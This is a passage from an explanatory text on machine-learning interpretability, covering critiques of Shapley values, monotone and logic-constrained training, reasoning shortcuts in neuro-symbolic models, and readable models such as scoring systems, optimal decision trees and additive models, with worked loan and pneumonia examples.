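The average change is 0.172, which is the switch's Shapley value. The four Shapley values must add up to −0.1875, the difference between silence and the average output, so each of the three sensors gets −0.120. The irrelevant switch therefore ranks above all three sensors by absolute value.

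Marques-Silva and Huang looked for such cases in all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. In 99.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature has a nonzero value for at least one prediction. In 62%, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one, and in 1.9%, an irrelevant feature ranks first. These percentages count a function even if only one of its sixteen predictions has the problem. An irrelevant feature ranks first in 1,664 of the roughly one million individual predictions, or 0.16%. The *Refutation* paper proves that examples of each problem exist for arbitrarily large numbers of features, but not that they are common among trained models.

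One can accept this arithmetic and still doubt the conclusion, because it depends on the premise that importance means logical relevance. Shapley's dummy property assigns zero only to a feature that does not change the output for any input. The switch does change the output when one sensor has failed, so the property doesn't apply to it. Its positive value correctly reflects that an alarm is more likely when the switch is on. The sensors' negative values reflect that working sensors make an alarm less likely, and in this case they outweigh the switch's value.

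Marques-Silva and Huang anticipate this reply and call it flawed, because the switch plays no role in keeping the alarm silent or in making it sound. They also find that, for 55% of the functions, irrelevant and relevant features have values of the same sign in some predictions, so a reader can't use the sign to pick out the irrelevant ones. This is a good argument against a common way of reading the values. A technician who wants to know what would set off the alarm should look at the sensors, but if she ranked the features by the size of their values, she would look at the switch. The argument is weaker against using the values to describe how the output differs from the average.

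Their criticism also applies to how researchers have described Shapley values. Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote that a feature with no influence on "the prediction" gets a contribution of zero. Most readers would take this to mean the individual prediction being explained, and the alarm is a counterexample to the claim when it is read that way.

Logical relevance also has weaknesses as a measure of importance. It doesn't rank the relevant features, even when all twenty are relevant, as they are for the applicant with twenty yeses. It also depends on which inputs count as possible. The default record is relevant to the approval of the applicant with three yeses, but it would be irrelevant if every possible applicant with steady income had one of the other two features. Whether a feature is relevant can therefore depend on whether a single rare kind of applicant counts as possible.

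Huang and Marques-Silva propose a corrected score, calculated from the full list of explanations, that ranks features while giving zero to irrelevant ones and a nonzero score to relevant ones. Another option is to keep Shapley's averaging over orders but replace the average output with 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. In the alarm example, each sensor then gets ⅓ and the switch gets 0. For the loan applicant with three yeses, income gets 0.667 and each of the other features gets 0.167, the same scores as when we compared her with an applicant with three noes.

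This second score gives no more credit to a set of features that fixes the prediction for 99.9% of inputs than to a set that fixes nothing. Both scores also take a lot of computation, since they require either finding all the explanations or running a solver on every set of features. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that any Shapley-style score that respects relevance is unlikely to be quick to compute, even for a class of logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley values can be computed quickly.

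Reviewers have disagreed about the critique. The NeurIPS conference rejected the *Refutation* paper in 2023, and its authors recommend reading the public reviews. *Communications of the ACM* later accepted an extensively revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*. Huang and Marques-Silva also report a practical problem that exists however importance is defined. In their comparisons, the SHAP program's rankings almost never matched those from exact Shapley values.

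## What does constraining a model during training explain?

Formal explainability uses solvers and verification programs to look for guarantees in a finished model. A developer can also build in a guarantee during training by restricting what the model can learn. She might fix whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, add a logical rule that the outputs should obey, or limit a feature's influence.

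### Monotonicity

Suppose a lender's records cover three equally large groups of applicants, and 40% of those with low incomes repaid their loans, 70% of those with middle incomes and 60% of those with high incomes. The lower rate for high incomes may be an accident of the sample, but an ordinary decision tree would separate the high-income group from the middle one and give it a lower score. Under a monotonicity constraint, the training program rejects any split on income that would give the higher incomes the lower score. The middle and high groups therefore stay together, and both get a score of 65%.

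Checking only the splits on income isn't enough, because later splits on other features can break the order. Suppose a tree splits on income first, with an average score of 0.5 on the low side and 0.7 on the high side, and then splits each side on account history. If a long history scores 0.8 on the low side and 0.75 on the high side, an applicant with a long history would get a lower score by earning more. A common remedy is to cap scores on the low side at the midpoint of the two averages, 0.6, and keep scores on the high side from falling below it. The 0.8 then becomes 0.6. This is stricter than necessary, because 0.75 would also have preserved the order. An ensemble adds up the scores of many trees, so if no tree's score falls as income rises, the total doesn't either.

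A neural network satisfies the constraint if it has no negative weights and its activation functions, which transform each neuron's value, never decrease. Raising an input then can't lower the value of any later neuron. In *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023) credit Joseph Sill with the idea of giving all weights the same sign, which he proposed in 1998, but object that most designs of this type can represent too few functions or are needlessly complex. For example, with the common activation function max(0, *z*), networks with non-negative weights can produce only curves that never become less steep, so they can't compute 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which never decreases but levels off after rising to 1.

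Nolte and colleagues start instead from a network *g* whose slope in every input lies between −λ and λ. They then add a straight line of slope λ for each feature in the set *S* that should be monotone:

*f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) + λ × Σ *x*ᵢ, where the sum runs over the features in *S*.

The slope of *f* in each of these features is between 0 and 2λ, so *f* never falls when one of them rises. The output can still rise or fall as the other features increase. With λ = 1, the function that levels off is *x* + *g*(*x*), where *g* is 0 up to *x* = 1 and then falls with slope −1.

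To limit the slope of *g*, the training program rescales the weights so that the layers together can't multiply a change in an input by more than λ. But *f* can be flat only where *g* falls at the maximum rate, and ordinary activation functions tend to weaken slopes from layer to layer. Nolte and colleagues therefore use an activation function that sorts the neurons' values within small groups, which preserves the slope because sorting reorders the values without shrinking them.

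Another approach is to penalise downward slopes at the training cases. This works with any network but doesn't rule out downward slopes between those cases. Some researchers add a solver that certifies the trained network or corrects its individual predictions, but Nolte and colleagues note that either can require too much computation to be practical.

#### What the guarantee tells an applicant

A monotonicity constraint distinguishes between the two income models that have identical SHAP values. It rules out model B, under which an applicant would lose by earning more. No slope in Nolte and colleagues' network can exceed 2λ, so the constraint also provides the limit on steepness that Bilodeau and colleagues had to assume when they proposed testing a model by running it.

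However, the applicant still doesn't know how much more she needs to earn, or whether earning more would help. Model C satisfies the constraint even though it gives everyone in the lower half of the income range the same score, and a model that refuses everyone satisfies it too. She also can't learn from the constraint why the lender refused her.

The guarantee also holds only if no other input changes. For one set of loan records, Nolte and colleagues required that the predicted risk of default never rise with income, credit score or length of employment, and never fall with bankruptcies or debt-to-income ratio. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job raises her income but resets her length of employment, so her predicted risk may go up.

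#### A use in particle physics

Every model in Nolte and colleagues' accuracy comparisons is monotone, so the comparisons don't show how much the constraint reduces performance. On the loan records, their network was right 65.4% of the time with 753 parameters, and the best earlier monotone method was right 65.2% of the time with 8,502. They do report that the constraint reduces performance on the task they designed the network for, selecting data at LHCb, a particle physics experiment at CERN.

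The experiments at CERN's collider produce over 100 terabytes of data per second, far too much to store, so a program called a trigger decides immediately which collisions to keep. LHCb looks for particles that contain a beauty or charm quark. These typically travel about a centimetre before they decay, so a large distance between the collision and the decay suggests that one was produced. But some of the uninteresting examples in the training data also have extremely large distances, and an ordinary network learned to reject anything that decays that far away. It would discard many of the longest-lived particles, possibly including unknown ones.

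The monotone network must score a greater distance at least as high as a smaller one. Overall, it finds a few percent fewer of the wanted particles, but the fraction it finds is nearly constant for lifetimes above a few picoseconds. Monotone decision trees also achieved a nearly constant fraction, but their jagged boundary can cause problems in later analysis.

LHCb accepted this trade-off and adopted the design for its current data-taking period, according to *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021). *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (2023) reports that the design replaced the decision trees in the general triggers for these particles. The constraint expresses a policy of keeping outliers even where past examples suggest rejecting them, but it doesn't explain why the network kept any particular collision.

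### Logical rules in the loss

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the recorded ones. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, add a second number that measures how far the outputs are from obeying a logical rule. If the network gives label *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, then

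semantic loss = −log Σ ( product of *p*ᵢ over the true labels × product of (1 − *p*ᵢ) over the false labels ),

where the sum runs over every combination of true and false labels that satisfies the rule. The sum is the probability of satisfying the rule if each label were an independent draw.

Suppose the rule is that exactly one of three labels is true, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.4.

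| The only true label | Probability |
|---|---|
| first | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.336 |
| second | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.036 |
| third | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.096 |
| **any one of them** | **0.468** |

The semantic loss is −log 0.468 = 0.76, using natural logarithms. The quickest way to reduce it is to lower the second and third probabilities and leave the first almost unchanged, which strengthens the network's leading guess. The rule does not specify which label is correct, so if the network were certain of the second label alone, the semantic loss would be zero even for a picture whose correct label is the first.

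Because the rule applies to every picture, the network can also learn from pictures without labels. With only 100 labelled handwritten digits, adding the semantic loss raised a network's accuracy from 78% to 98%. But a simpler penalty on uncertain predictions, which involves no logic, raised it to 96%, so most of the gain seems to have come from making the network's predictions more confident. When all the digits were labelled, the semantic loss made almost no difference because the network's predictions already followed the rule.

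The effect was larger in tasks with few valid outputs. In one, a network had to mark the shortest path through a 4-by-4 grid with some connections missing. In another, it had to predict how a person would rank four kinds of sushi.

| Task | Output obeys the rule | Whole output correct | Individual parts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| paths, ordinary loss | 7.0% | 5.6% | 85.9% |
| paths, with semantic loss | 69.9% | 28.5% | 83.1% |
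| rankings, ordinary loss | 2.7% | 1.0% | 75.8% |
| rankings, with semantic loss | 55.3% | 13.6% | 72.4% |

Even with the semantic loss, 30% of the path outputs broke the rule, and another 41% were valid paths but the wrong ones. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) explains that using the rule only in training doesn't guarantee that outputs will follow it, because the finished network makes its predictions without it. Even a network with zero semantic loss on the training data might break the rule on new cases.

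A developer who needs a guarantee that a model will follow a rule can build the rule into the model. In DeepProbLog, a programming language for such models, a neural network estimates the probabilities of concepts, such as whether there is a red light ahead. For each decision, a reasoning layer then adds up the probabilities of the combinations of concepts that imply it, and gives a probability of zero to any decision that would break the rule. The number of combinations can grow exponentially, so DeepProbLog first tries to compile the rule into a compact circuit of additions and multiplications. This approach also seems to provide an explanation for each decision, such as that the car stopped because there was a red light and the rule requires cars to stop at red lights.

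### Reasoning shortcuts

That explanation is correct only if the network's "red light" output really detects red lights. Suppose a lender's network reads scanned applications and reports the three yes/no features, and a reasoning layer then applies the loan rule to them. The training data contain the applications and the correct decisions but not the features, which is common because labelling every concept is expensive. The rule treats the default record and account history alike, so a network that swaps them still gets every decision right. An applicant with steady income, a clean record and a short history will get her loan, but the explanation will include a long history that she doesn't have.

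Swapping is only one of many possible errors. Three combinations of features lead to approval and five lead to refusal, and the network can report any combination in place of another from the same group without changing a decision. There are therefore 3³ × 5⁵ = 84,375 ways to read the applications and always reach the right decision, but only one of them reads all three features correctly. Training on more applications labeled with decisions wouldn't help, because all 84,375 give the right decision for every possible applicant.

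Marconato and colleagues call such an error a reasoning shortcut and stress that it can occur even when the rule is correct and complete and the training data contain no mistakes. In their main example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that confuses the two still stops whenever it should, but it reports a red light when the camera shows only a pedestrian. The explanation correctly names the output that triggered the stop but gives the passenger false information about the street. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as the one between the two reasons for stopping. The semantic loss doesn't avoid shortcuts either. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) points out that DeepProbLog's reasoning layer affects the network exactly as the semantic loss does.

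Shortcuts do no harm if people only want accurate decisions that comply with the rule, but they become dangerous when someone reuses the concepts. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, describe an ambulance whose rule lets it cross red lights in an emergency. If its network confused pedestrians with red lights, the ambulance would then drive on when there were pedestrians in the road. A formal proof that a car always stops for pedestrians would fail in the same way, because it would apply to whatever the network labels "pedestrian".

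Experiments show that networks can learn the concepts badly. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) measured this in *Right for the Right Reasons* with the F1 score, which combines the share of a concept's detections that are correct with the share of its occurrences that the network detects. Averaged over concepts, standard DeepProbLog scored 4% on a task based on handwritten digits and 25% on a task based on patterns of coloured shapes. The F1 score covers only the concepts, so a low score doesn't show whether the network used a shortcut or also got the final answers wrong. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), which tested ordinary networks and networks with reasoning layers, calls obtaining high-quality concepts "a far-from-solved problem".

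Andolfi and Giunchiglia raised the two scores to 96% and 94% with one labelled example per concept. Their network turns each picture into a point in space and uses the labelled example's point as the concept's prototype. It then classifies other pictures by their distance from the prototypes. During training, the point for a picture without concept labels moves according to both the rule and its similarity to each prototype. The method still needs the labelled examples because the rule doesn't specify what each concept looks like.

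Reading each concept from a separate source can also help. If the lender's network infers income only from payslips, defaults only from a credit report and account history only from bank statements, only the correct reading gets every decision right. But separation isn't always enough. Marconato and colleagues consider a network that learns to read digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding the example 4 + 4 = 8 would force it to read 4 correctly, and therefore 5 too.

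### Penalties on feature importance

Instead of stating a rule about outputs, a developer can specify which features shouldn't matter. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, ask an annotator to mark the irrelevant features of some training cases. They set *A* to 1 for each marked feature *d* of case *n*, and to 0 everywhere else. The network then minimises

prediction loss + λ₁ × Σₙ Σ_d ( *A*ₙ_d × ∂/∂*x*ₙ_d Σₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ )² + λ₂ × Σ θᵢ²,

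where *ŷ*ₙₖ is the predicted probability of class *k* for case *n*, and θᵢ are the network's parameters. The middle term grows when a small change to a marked feature would change the log-probabilities. The last term is a standard penalty on large parameters. Ross and colleagues don't reward large gradients for relevant features, because a network that is already confident can have a small gradient even for a feature it relies on.

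For the same reason, a low penalty doesn't prove that a score is independent of income. A score that jumps from 0 to 1 when income passes 0.5, and is flat everywhere else, would incur no penalty even though it depends entirely on income. The formula can also miss a dependence on income when there are only two classes. If *p* is the probability of one of them, the quantity inside the brackets equals (1 − 2*p*) times the slope of the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This is zero at *p* = 0.5 however steep the slope is, so the penalty misses the applicants whose decisions are closest. Penalising SHAP values wouldn't solve the problem, because in model C one applicant's income has a SHAP value of zero even though her score rises with it.

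A low penalty therefore shows that one attribution measure is small on the training cases. Training a model to keep that measure small also makes it less useful as independent evidence. For example, if a developer trained a network to give race a low importance score, an auditor who computes the same score learns little from a low result.

#### Tests on altered data

To test whether the network still relies on a feature, researchers can change that feature in the test data so that it no longer predicts the answer. Ross and colleagues did this with Decoy MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with a small grey patch in one corner of each picture. In the training pictures, the patch's shade reveals the digit, but in the test pictures the shade is random. A network that was 96% accurate on ordinary test digits was only 55% accurate on these, because it had learned to use the patch. When annotations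 marked the patches as irrelevant, the penalty restored its accuracy to the ordinary level.

They also combined measurements of iris flowers with measurements of breast tumours, so that a network could predict the label from either. The network's average accuracy was 92%, but fell to 81% when they removed the iris measurements from the test cases. When they trained the network with a penalty on the iris measurements, its accuracy was almost the same with or without them. Both results are good evidence that reliance changed, because they are based on the network's predictions rather than on gradients.

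If the penalty weight λ₁ is too large, the network fails to learn the prediction task and does no better than random guessing. Developers usually choose such settings by checking accuracy on held-back cases, but here those cases may contain the same misleading pattern as the training data. Ross and colleagues instead recommend increasing λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the prediction loss. The method can work with few annotations. In an experiment with coloured images that two rules could classify, penalising one rule in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, made the network learn the other. Fifty annotated images were enough if every training step included some of them.

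#### Race in the Adult dataset

In *Logic Constraints to Feature Importances*, Picchiotti and Gori (2021) extend the idea to other attribution methods and to logical statements about importance. Their program scales the attributions for each case so that the largest is 1. The developer writes a condition, such as "for every person, the importance of race is below *c*", and the program adds a penalty that depends on how far the attributions violate it. The developer can also constrain features that correlate with race, in proportion to the correlation.

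They tested this on the Adult dataset, which contains 48,842 people and records whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. The network had a single hidden layer of four neurons, and they computed attributions with relevance propagation. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner. The fairness measure is the difference in how often the model predicts a high income for white and non-white people. It is calculated separately for actual high earners and actual low earners, then averaged, so zero means no gap.

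| Method | AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 0.809 | −0.104 |
| race left out | 0.781 | −0.080 |
| undersampling | 0.797 | −0.036 |
| reweighting the training cases | 0.792 | −0.062 |
| constraint on race and correlated features | 0.810 | −0.063 |

Picchiotti and Gori conclude that their method improves fairness without losing accuracy. The table only weakly supports this, because the results have no error bars and undersampling left a smaller gap. The AUC of the model trained without race is also puzzling. A network that doesn't use race has only the other features, so it shouldn't have an inherent advantage over one trained without it. The 0.029 difference may therefore come from how these tiny networks happened to train.

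They also ran a more direct test, changing the recorded race of one group and counting how many of its members the model then predicted to be high earners. As they strengthened the constraint, the effect of this change fell to zero. This is better evidence that the model had stopped responding to the race feature than a low importance score would be. But a gap between the groups remained, which they attribute to correlated features. It narrowed further when they constrained those features too.

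Changing one feature at a time can't show that a model has replaced one feature with another that carries the same information. In the town where a clean record always comes with a long account history, a lender might penalise a network for using the default record, and the network could switch to account history without changing any decisions. Changing the default record would then have no effect, and the lender might conclude that past defaults no longer matter. To detect the switch, the lender needs to test the network on applicants whose record and history point to different decisions, just as Decoy MNIST needed test pictures in which the patch and the digit didn't match.

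### When the imposed knowledge is wrong

A monotone model's predictions follow the required ordering even if that ordering is false. If people with high incomes repay less often than those with middle incomes, the lender's constrained tree overestimates repayment for the high-income group and underestimates it for the middle-income group, by five percentage points each. If the lender mistakenly requires that the score never rise with income, the program rejects every split on income. Without other features, the tree then gives everyone the overall average of 57%.

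Training a network with a false logical rule can teach it to reject correct labels. Suppose the rule says that every picture has exactly one label, but a picture shows both a cat and a dog. If the network gives each animal a probability of 0.9 and a third label a probability of 0, the rule holds with probability 0.18 and the semantic loss is 1.71. Lowering either animal's probability to 0.1 would cut the loss to 0.20, so training pushes the network to drop one of them. A reasoning layer that enforced the same rule could not output both labels.

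Ross and colleagues penalised the use of marked features rather than deleting them, because annotators can be wrong. With a moderate penalty, a network can still use a marked feature if it improves the predictions enough. But when they penalised both of the rules that could classify the coloured images, the network could only guess.

Imposing correct knowledge can reduce a model's accuracy, so a drop in accuracy isn't a reliable sign that the knowledge is wrong. In the pneumonia records described earlier, patients with asthma died less often. If the hospital had required that asthma never lower the predicted risk, its model would have fitted those records less well, although the requirement is medically correct. A lender who imposes a false ordering on income would also see a worse fit. The hospital can defend its constraint only with knowledge from outside the records, in this case that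 asthmatic patients got earlier treatment.

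## Which models can people read directly?

A constraint such as monotonicity fixes only one aspect of a model's behaviour, and the rest stays hidden. A lender or hospital can instead train a model that people can read in full. For tabular data, where each case is a row of named features, the main choices are scoring systems, rule lists, decision trees and additive models.

The loan rule fits the first three exactly. A scoring system gives points for each feature and compares the total with a cutoff:

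| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| steady income | 2 |
| no past default | 1 |
| long account history | 1 |
| **needed for approval** | **3** |

Steady income plus one other advantage scores 3 points, while a clean record and a long history without steady income score only 2. A sum with one term per feature can't equal the rule's output of 0 or 1 in every case, but here the sum only has to fall on the right side of the cutoff.

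In a rule list, the first rule that applies decides:

1. If the applicant has steady income and no past default, approve.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has steady income and a long history, approve.
3. Otherwise, refuse.

A decision tree tests one feature at a time until it reaches an endpoint, or leaf, that holds the decision. This one has four leaves:

- no steady income: refuse
- steady income
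  - no past default: approve
  - past default
    - long history: approve
    - short history: refuse

### Choosing the points

The quickest way to make a scoring system is to fit a linear formula and round its coefficients, but rounding can change decisions. Suppose the fitted formula gives 1.4 points for income and 0.6 for each other feature, and approves applicants who score at least 1.8, which matches the loan rule's decisions. Rounding to whole numbers makes every feature worth 1 point and raises the threshold to 2, so the rounded formula can approve people with no steady income.

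A program can search the whole-number points directly instead. If each of ten features can get between −5 and 5 points, there are about 26 billion combinations. A method called branch and bound avoids trying most of them. The program fixes the points for a few features and lets the others take any value, including fractions, which makes the problem much easier. No whole-number choice for the other features can fit the data better than the best fractional choice. If that fractional choice fits worse than the best scoring system found so far, the program discards every combination that includes those fixed points. Once it has tried or discarded every combination, the best system it has found is provably the best within the allowed range. RiskSLIM, a program by Ustun and Rudin, works in roughly this way.

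Doctors use one score made this way, 2HELPS2B, to estimate the seizure risk of hospital patients on brain-wave monitoring. It gives 1 point for each of five findings, such as an earlier seizure, and 2 points for a sixth, brief bursts of rhythmic activity. A total of 0 means a risk of about 5%, and a total of 3 means 50%. Struck and colleagues reported in 2017 that its AUC was 0.82, so it ranked a patient who had a seizure above one who didn't about 82% of the time.

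### Growing a tree greedily

Most tree programs, including the widely used CART and C4.5, are greedy. They choose the split that looks best now, divide the cases, do the same within each group, and never go back. A common measure of a split is entropy,

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share of a group that gets approved. Entropy is 0 if the whole group gets the same decision and 1 if half of it gets each. The program chooses the feature that leaves the lowest average entropy, weighted by group size. For the loan rule, splitting on income leaves 0.41 and splitting on either other feature leaves 0.91, so income comes first.

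Greedy programs don't use accuracy for this choice because a useful split can leave it unchanged. After the split on income, approving everyone with steady income is wrong for one applicant in eight. Splitting that group by default record leaves the same number of errors, so a program that measured accuracy would find no gain and stop. But the split lowers entropy within the group from 0.81 to 0.5, and the next split, on account history, removes the remaining errors.

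Choosing splits by entropy can also produce a poor tree. Suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of its two switches is up, which happens half the time. The records also show whether it is evening, which matches the lamp's state 60% of the time, whatever the positions of the switches. Neither switch alone gives any information about the lamp, so a greedy program splits on evening first. After that, neither switch alone helps in either half. The program either stops with a tree that is right 60% of the time or continues and needs eight leaves. A tree that uses only the switches is always right and needs four leaves. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, observe that a greedy program may need many extra splits to undo a mistake near the top, which makes the tree less accurate and harder to read.

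### Searching for the best tree or rule list

Hu and colleagues instead search for the tree with the lowest cost, defined as

cost = share of training cases the tree gets wrong + λ × number of leaves.

With λ = 0.05, an extra leaf must improve accuracy by five percentage points to offset its penalty. The objective values for the loan rule are as follows.

| Tree | Leaves | Errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
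| refuse everyone | 1 | 0.375 | 0.425 |
| income only | 2 | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| income, then default record | 3 | 0.125 | 0.275 |
| income, default record, history | 4 | 0 | 0.200 |

Once the program has found the last tree, it can ignore all others with four or more leaves, because their leaves alone carry a penalty of at least 0.20. It can also discard smaller trees before finishing them. Suppose it splits on the default record first and refuses everyone with a past default. That leaf wrongly refuses the one applicant in eight who has a past default, steady income and a long history. However the program classifies the other applicants, the tree will have at least that error and two leaves, so its total penalty will be at least 0.225. The program therefore discards every tree that contains this leaf.

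Another bound comes from cases that no tree can separate. If ten applicants have identical features and three failed to repay, every tree gets at least three of the ten wrong. Hu and colleagues found that this bound and one based on looking a single split ahead helped most, cutting the time to reach the best tree by a factor of at least 100. Such savings are necessary because ten yes/no features allow about five million trees of depth three or less, and nearly 10²¹ of depth four or less. Proving that a tree is the best can take much longer than finding it. On a set of criminal records with 12 features, the program found the best tree in about 5% of its running time and spent the rest on the proof.

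Hu and colleagues adapted the method from CORELS, a program for learning rule lists, which Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) presented in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. As *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) describes it, CORELS extends partial lists one rule at a time and discards any whose lower bound on the objective exceeds the best value found so far. The order in which it tries the partial lists affects only its speed. Bounds work especially well for rule lists because later rules can't correct earlier ones. For example, a loan list that begins "if the history is long, approve" is already wrong about the quarter of applicants who have a long history but no steady income.

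There are also far fewer rule lists than trees. With ten features and at most two conditions per rule, there are 55 possible rules and about eight million lists of up to four rules. On datasets with thousands of cases and hundreds of candidate rules, CORELS usually found the best list in seconds and proved it optimal within about ten minutes.

"Provably best" means best for the training data and the chosen λ. If λ were 0.07 instead of 0.05, the income-only tree would have a lower objective than the four-leaf loan tree (0.265 against 0.28), so the best tree would approve everyone with steady income. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) compared optimal and greedy trees on 109 real datasets and found that tuning the limit on a tree's size was essential. The optimal trees were smaller and more accurate on average. With well-tuned sizes, they were also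 less prone than the greedy trees to fitting accidents in the training data, which some researchers had feared an exhaustive search would do.

Earlier comparisons disagreed about whether greedy or optimal trees were more accurate, mainly because some limited the depth of the trees and others didn't. In tests with growing amounts of data, greedy trees of unlimited depth matched or beat the accuracy of optimal trees but never became as small. Searching for an optimal tree therefore helps mostly by producing a shorter tree for a given accuracy.

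The search still takes too long for deep trees or hundreds of features. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, found that greedy splits hurt a tree's performance mostly near the top and very little near the leaves. Their program searches every combination of splits down to a chosen depth and assumes greedy splits below that. It then replaces the greedy lower parts with the best possible subtrees. They report that this is over 100 times faster than a full search, with a negligible loss in performance.

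### Additive models

A tree or rule list that uses age has to cut it into a few ranges. An additive model draws a curve for it instead, and adds up the heights of all the features' curves. For a yes/no outcome with probability *p*, the formula is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

The left side is the log-odds, and β₀ is a baseline. The first sum has one curve for each feature, and the second has one term for each of a few chosen pairs of features. People can read each pair term as a coloured map. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) give an example in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, from a model that predicts deaths from pneumonia. Risk rises with age among patients without cancer but is highest for the youngest among those with cancer, so a single age curve couldn't show both patterns.

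*GAM(e) Changer or Not?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022) traces how researchers have fitted the curves. In the 1980s they used splines, which join short polynomial pieces and are often too smooth for real data. Later they used collections of small decision trees, which can show sudden jumps, and then added pairs of features. The explainable boosting machine, a public program from 2019, combines the trees and the pairs. Neural additive models use a small neural network for each feature instead of trees.

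The explainable boosting machine learns from one feature at a time. It starts by predicting the average rate for everyone. It then fits a small tree that uses only the first feature to the errors that remain, and adds a small fraction of that tree's output to the predictions. It does the same with each of the other features in turn, then cycles through all of them many times. Each tree uses only one feature, so the program can add up all the trees for a feature such as age to get that feature's curve. It also ranks pairs of features by how much of the remaining error they explain, and adds the top few to the model.

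#### Reading a prediction from the curves

Caruana and colleagues shift each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero. In their pneumonia data, about one patient in ten died, which makes the baseline −2.20. For an 86-year-old patient with a fever above 41.5°C, age adds 0.35 and the fever adds 1. If all the other terms are zero, the total is −0.85, which corresponds to a 30% risk of death.

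This breakdown is exact only in log-odds, because the model computed the prediction by adding up these heights on that scale. The change in probability depends on the patient's other contributions. The same fever raises the risk from 10% to 23% for a patient with no other contributions, but from 14% to 30% for the 86-year-old.

If the model has no pair terms, the heights are also the SHAP values of the log-odds, calculated with marginal averaging. But an applicant who sees the lender's whole income curve can tell whether earning more would raise her score, which she can't learn from her SHAP value alone.

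### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large American project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a rule-learning program trained on the same kind of data learned the misleading pattern described earlier, that patients with asthma were less likely to die. They were less likely to die because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care, which worked very well. Using the pattern to send asthmatic patients home would have denied them the care that had kept them alive.

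The researchers rejected the neural networks and used logistic regression, a linear model of the log-odds. Caruana and colleagues stress that the researchers could have fixed the asthma problem in a neural network, for example by removing the feature, but worried that the network might have learned similar patterns that nobody knew about. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for instance, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression made the asthma mistake too, but the researchers could see the negative weight on asthma and change it.

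About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 patients from one of the project's datasets. It had 46 curves and ten pairs, and the asthma curve again showed a lower risk. They describe two ways to edit that curve. One is to set it to zero, so that asthma doesn't affect the prediction. Because each curve averages zero, this doesn't shift the overall level of the predictions. The other is to redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk, but someone has to decide by how much, because the records contain too few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care to provide that number. Caruana and colleagues don't report testing an edited model, and the same records would be a poor test because the asthmatic patients in them did do better.

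The curves also revealed problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the data had apparently entered normal rates as 0. In the age curve, the risk jumped at 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance, and the second might be an artefact. Readers could see these jumps and question them, but they couldn't determine the cause from the curves alone.

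### Shared effects, long models and obscure features

When features are correlated, a model can divide their joint effect among the curves in many ways. Suppose a clean record always comes with a long history and a past default always comes with a short one, and applicants with a clean record should score 1 point higher than the rest. The explainable boosting machine updates the record's curve first, and each update covers a tenth of the remaining difference. The record's curve gets 0.1, leaving 0.9, then the history curve gets 0.09, and the updates keep alternating. In the end, the record's curve accounts for 0.53 of the point and the history curve for 0.47. If each update covered the whole remaining difference, the record's curve would account for the full point.

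Any division between the record and the history that adds up to 1 gives every real applicant the same score. Even 1.5 for the record and −0.5 for the history works, though it makes a long history appear to count against the applicant. All these curves correctly describe what their models compute, but none shows how much either feature matters in the world. Caruana and colleagues warn that, for this reason, adding or removing a feature and retraining the model can change the other curves. Correlation also makes editing less effective, because a lender who deleted the record's curve, hoping to ignore past defaults, would remove only about half of their effect.

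Additive models also stop being readable as a whole when they have too many terms. Caruana and colleagues trained one on 195,901 patients, with nearly 4,000 features and 4,456 terms, to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. They examined the six terms that added most to the predicted risk for each of three patients, rather than the whole model. They say that six terms don't give a full explanation, and that often fewer than 100 terms matter for one patient. The explanation of each prediction is still exact, but the main protection in the pneumonia case was that somebody could look through every curve. An error like the asthma one could easily go unnoticed among 4,456 terms, particularly if it lowered the predicted risk and the reader looked only at terms that raised it.

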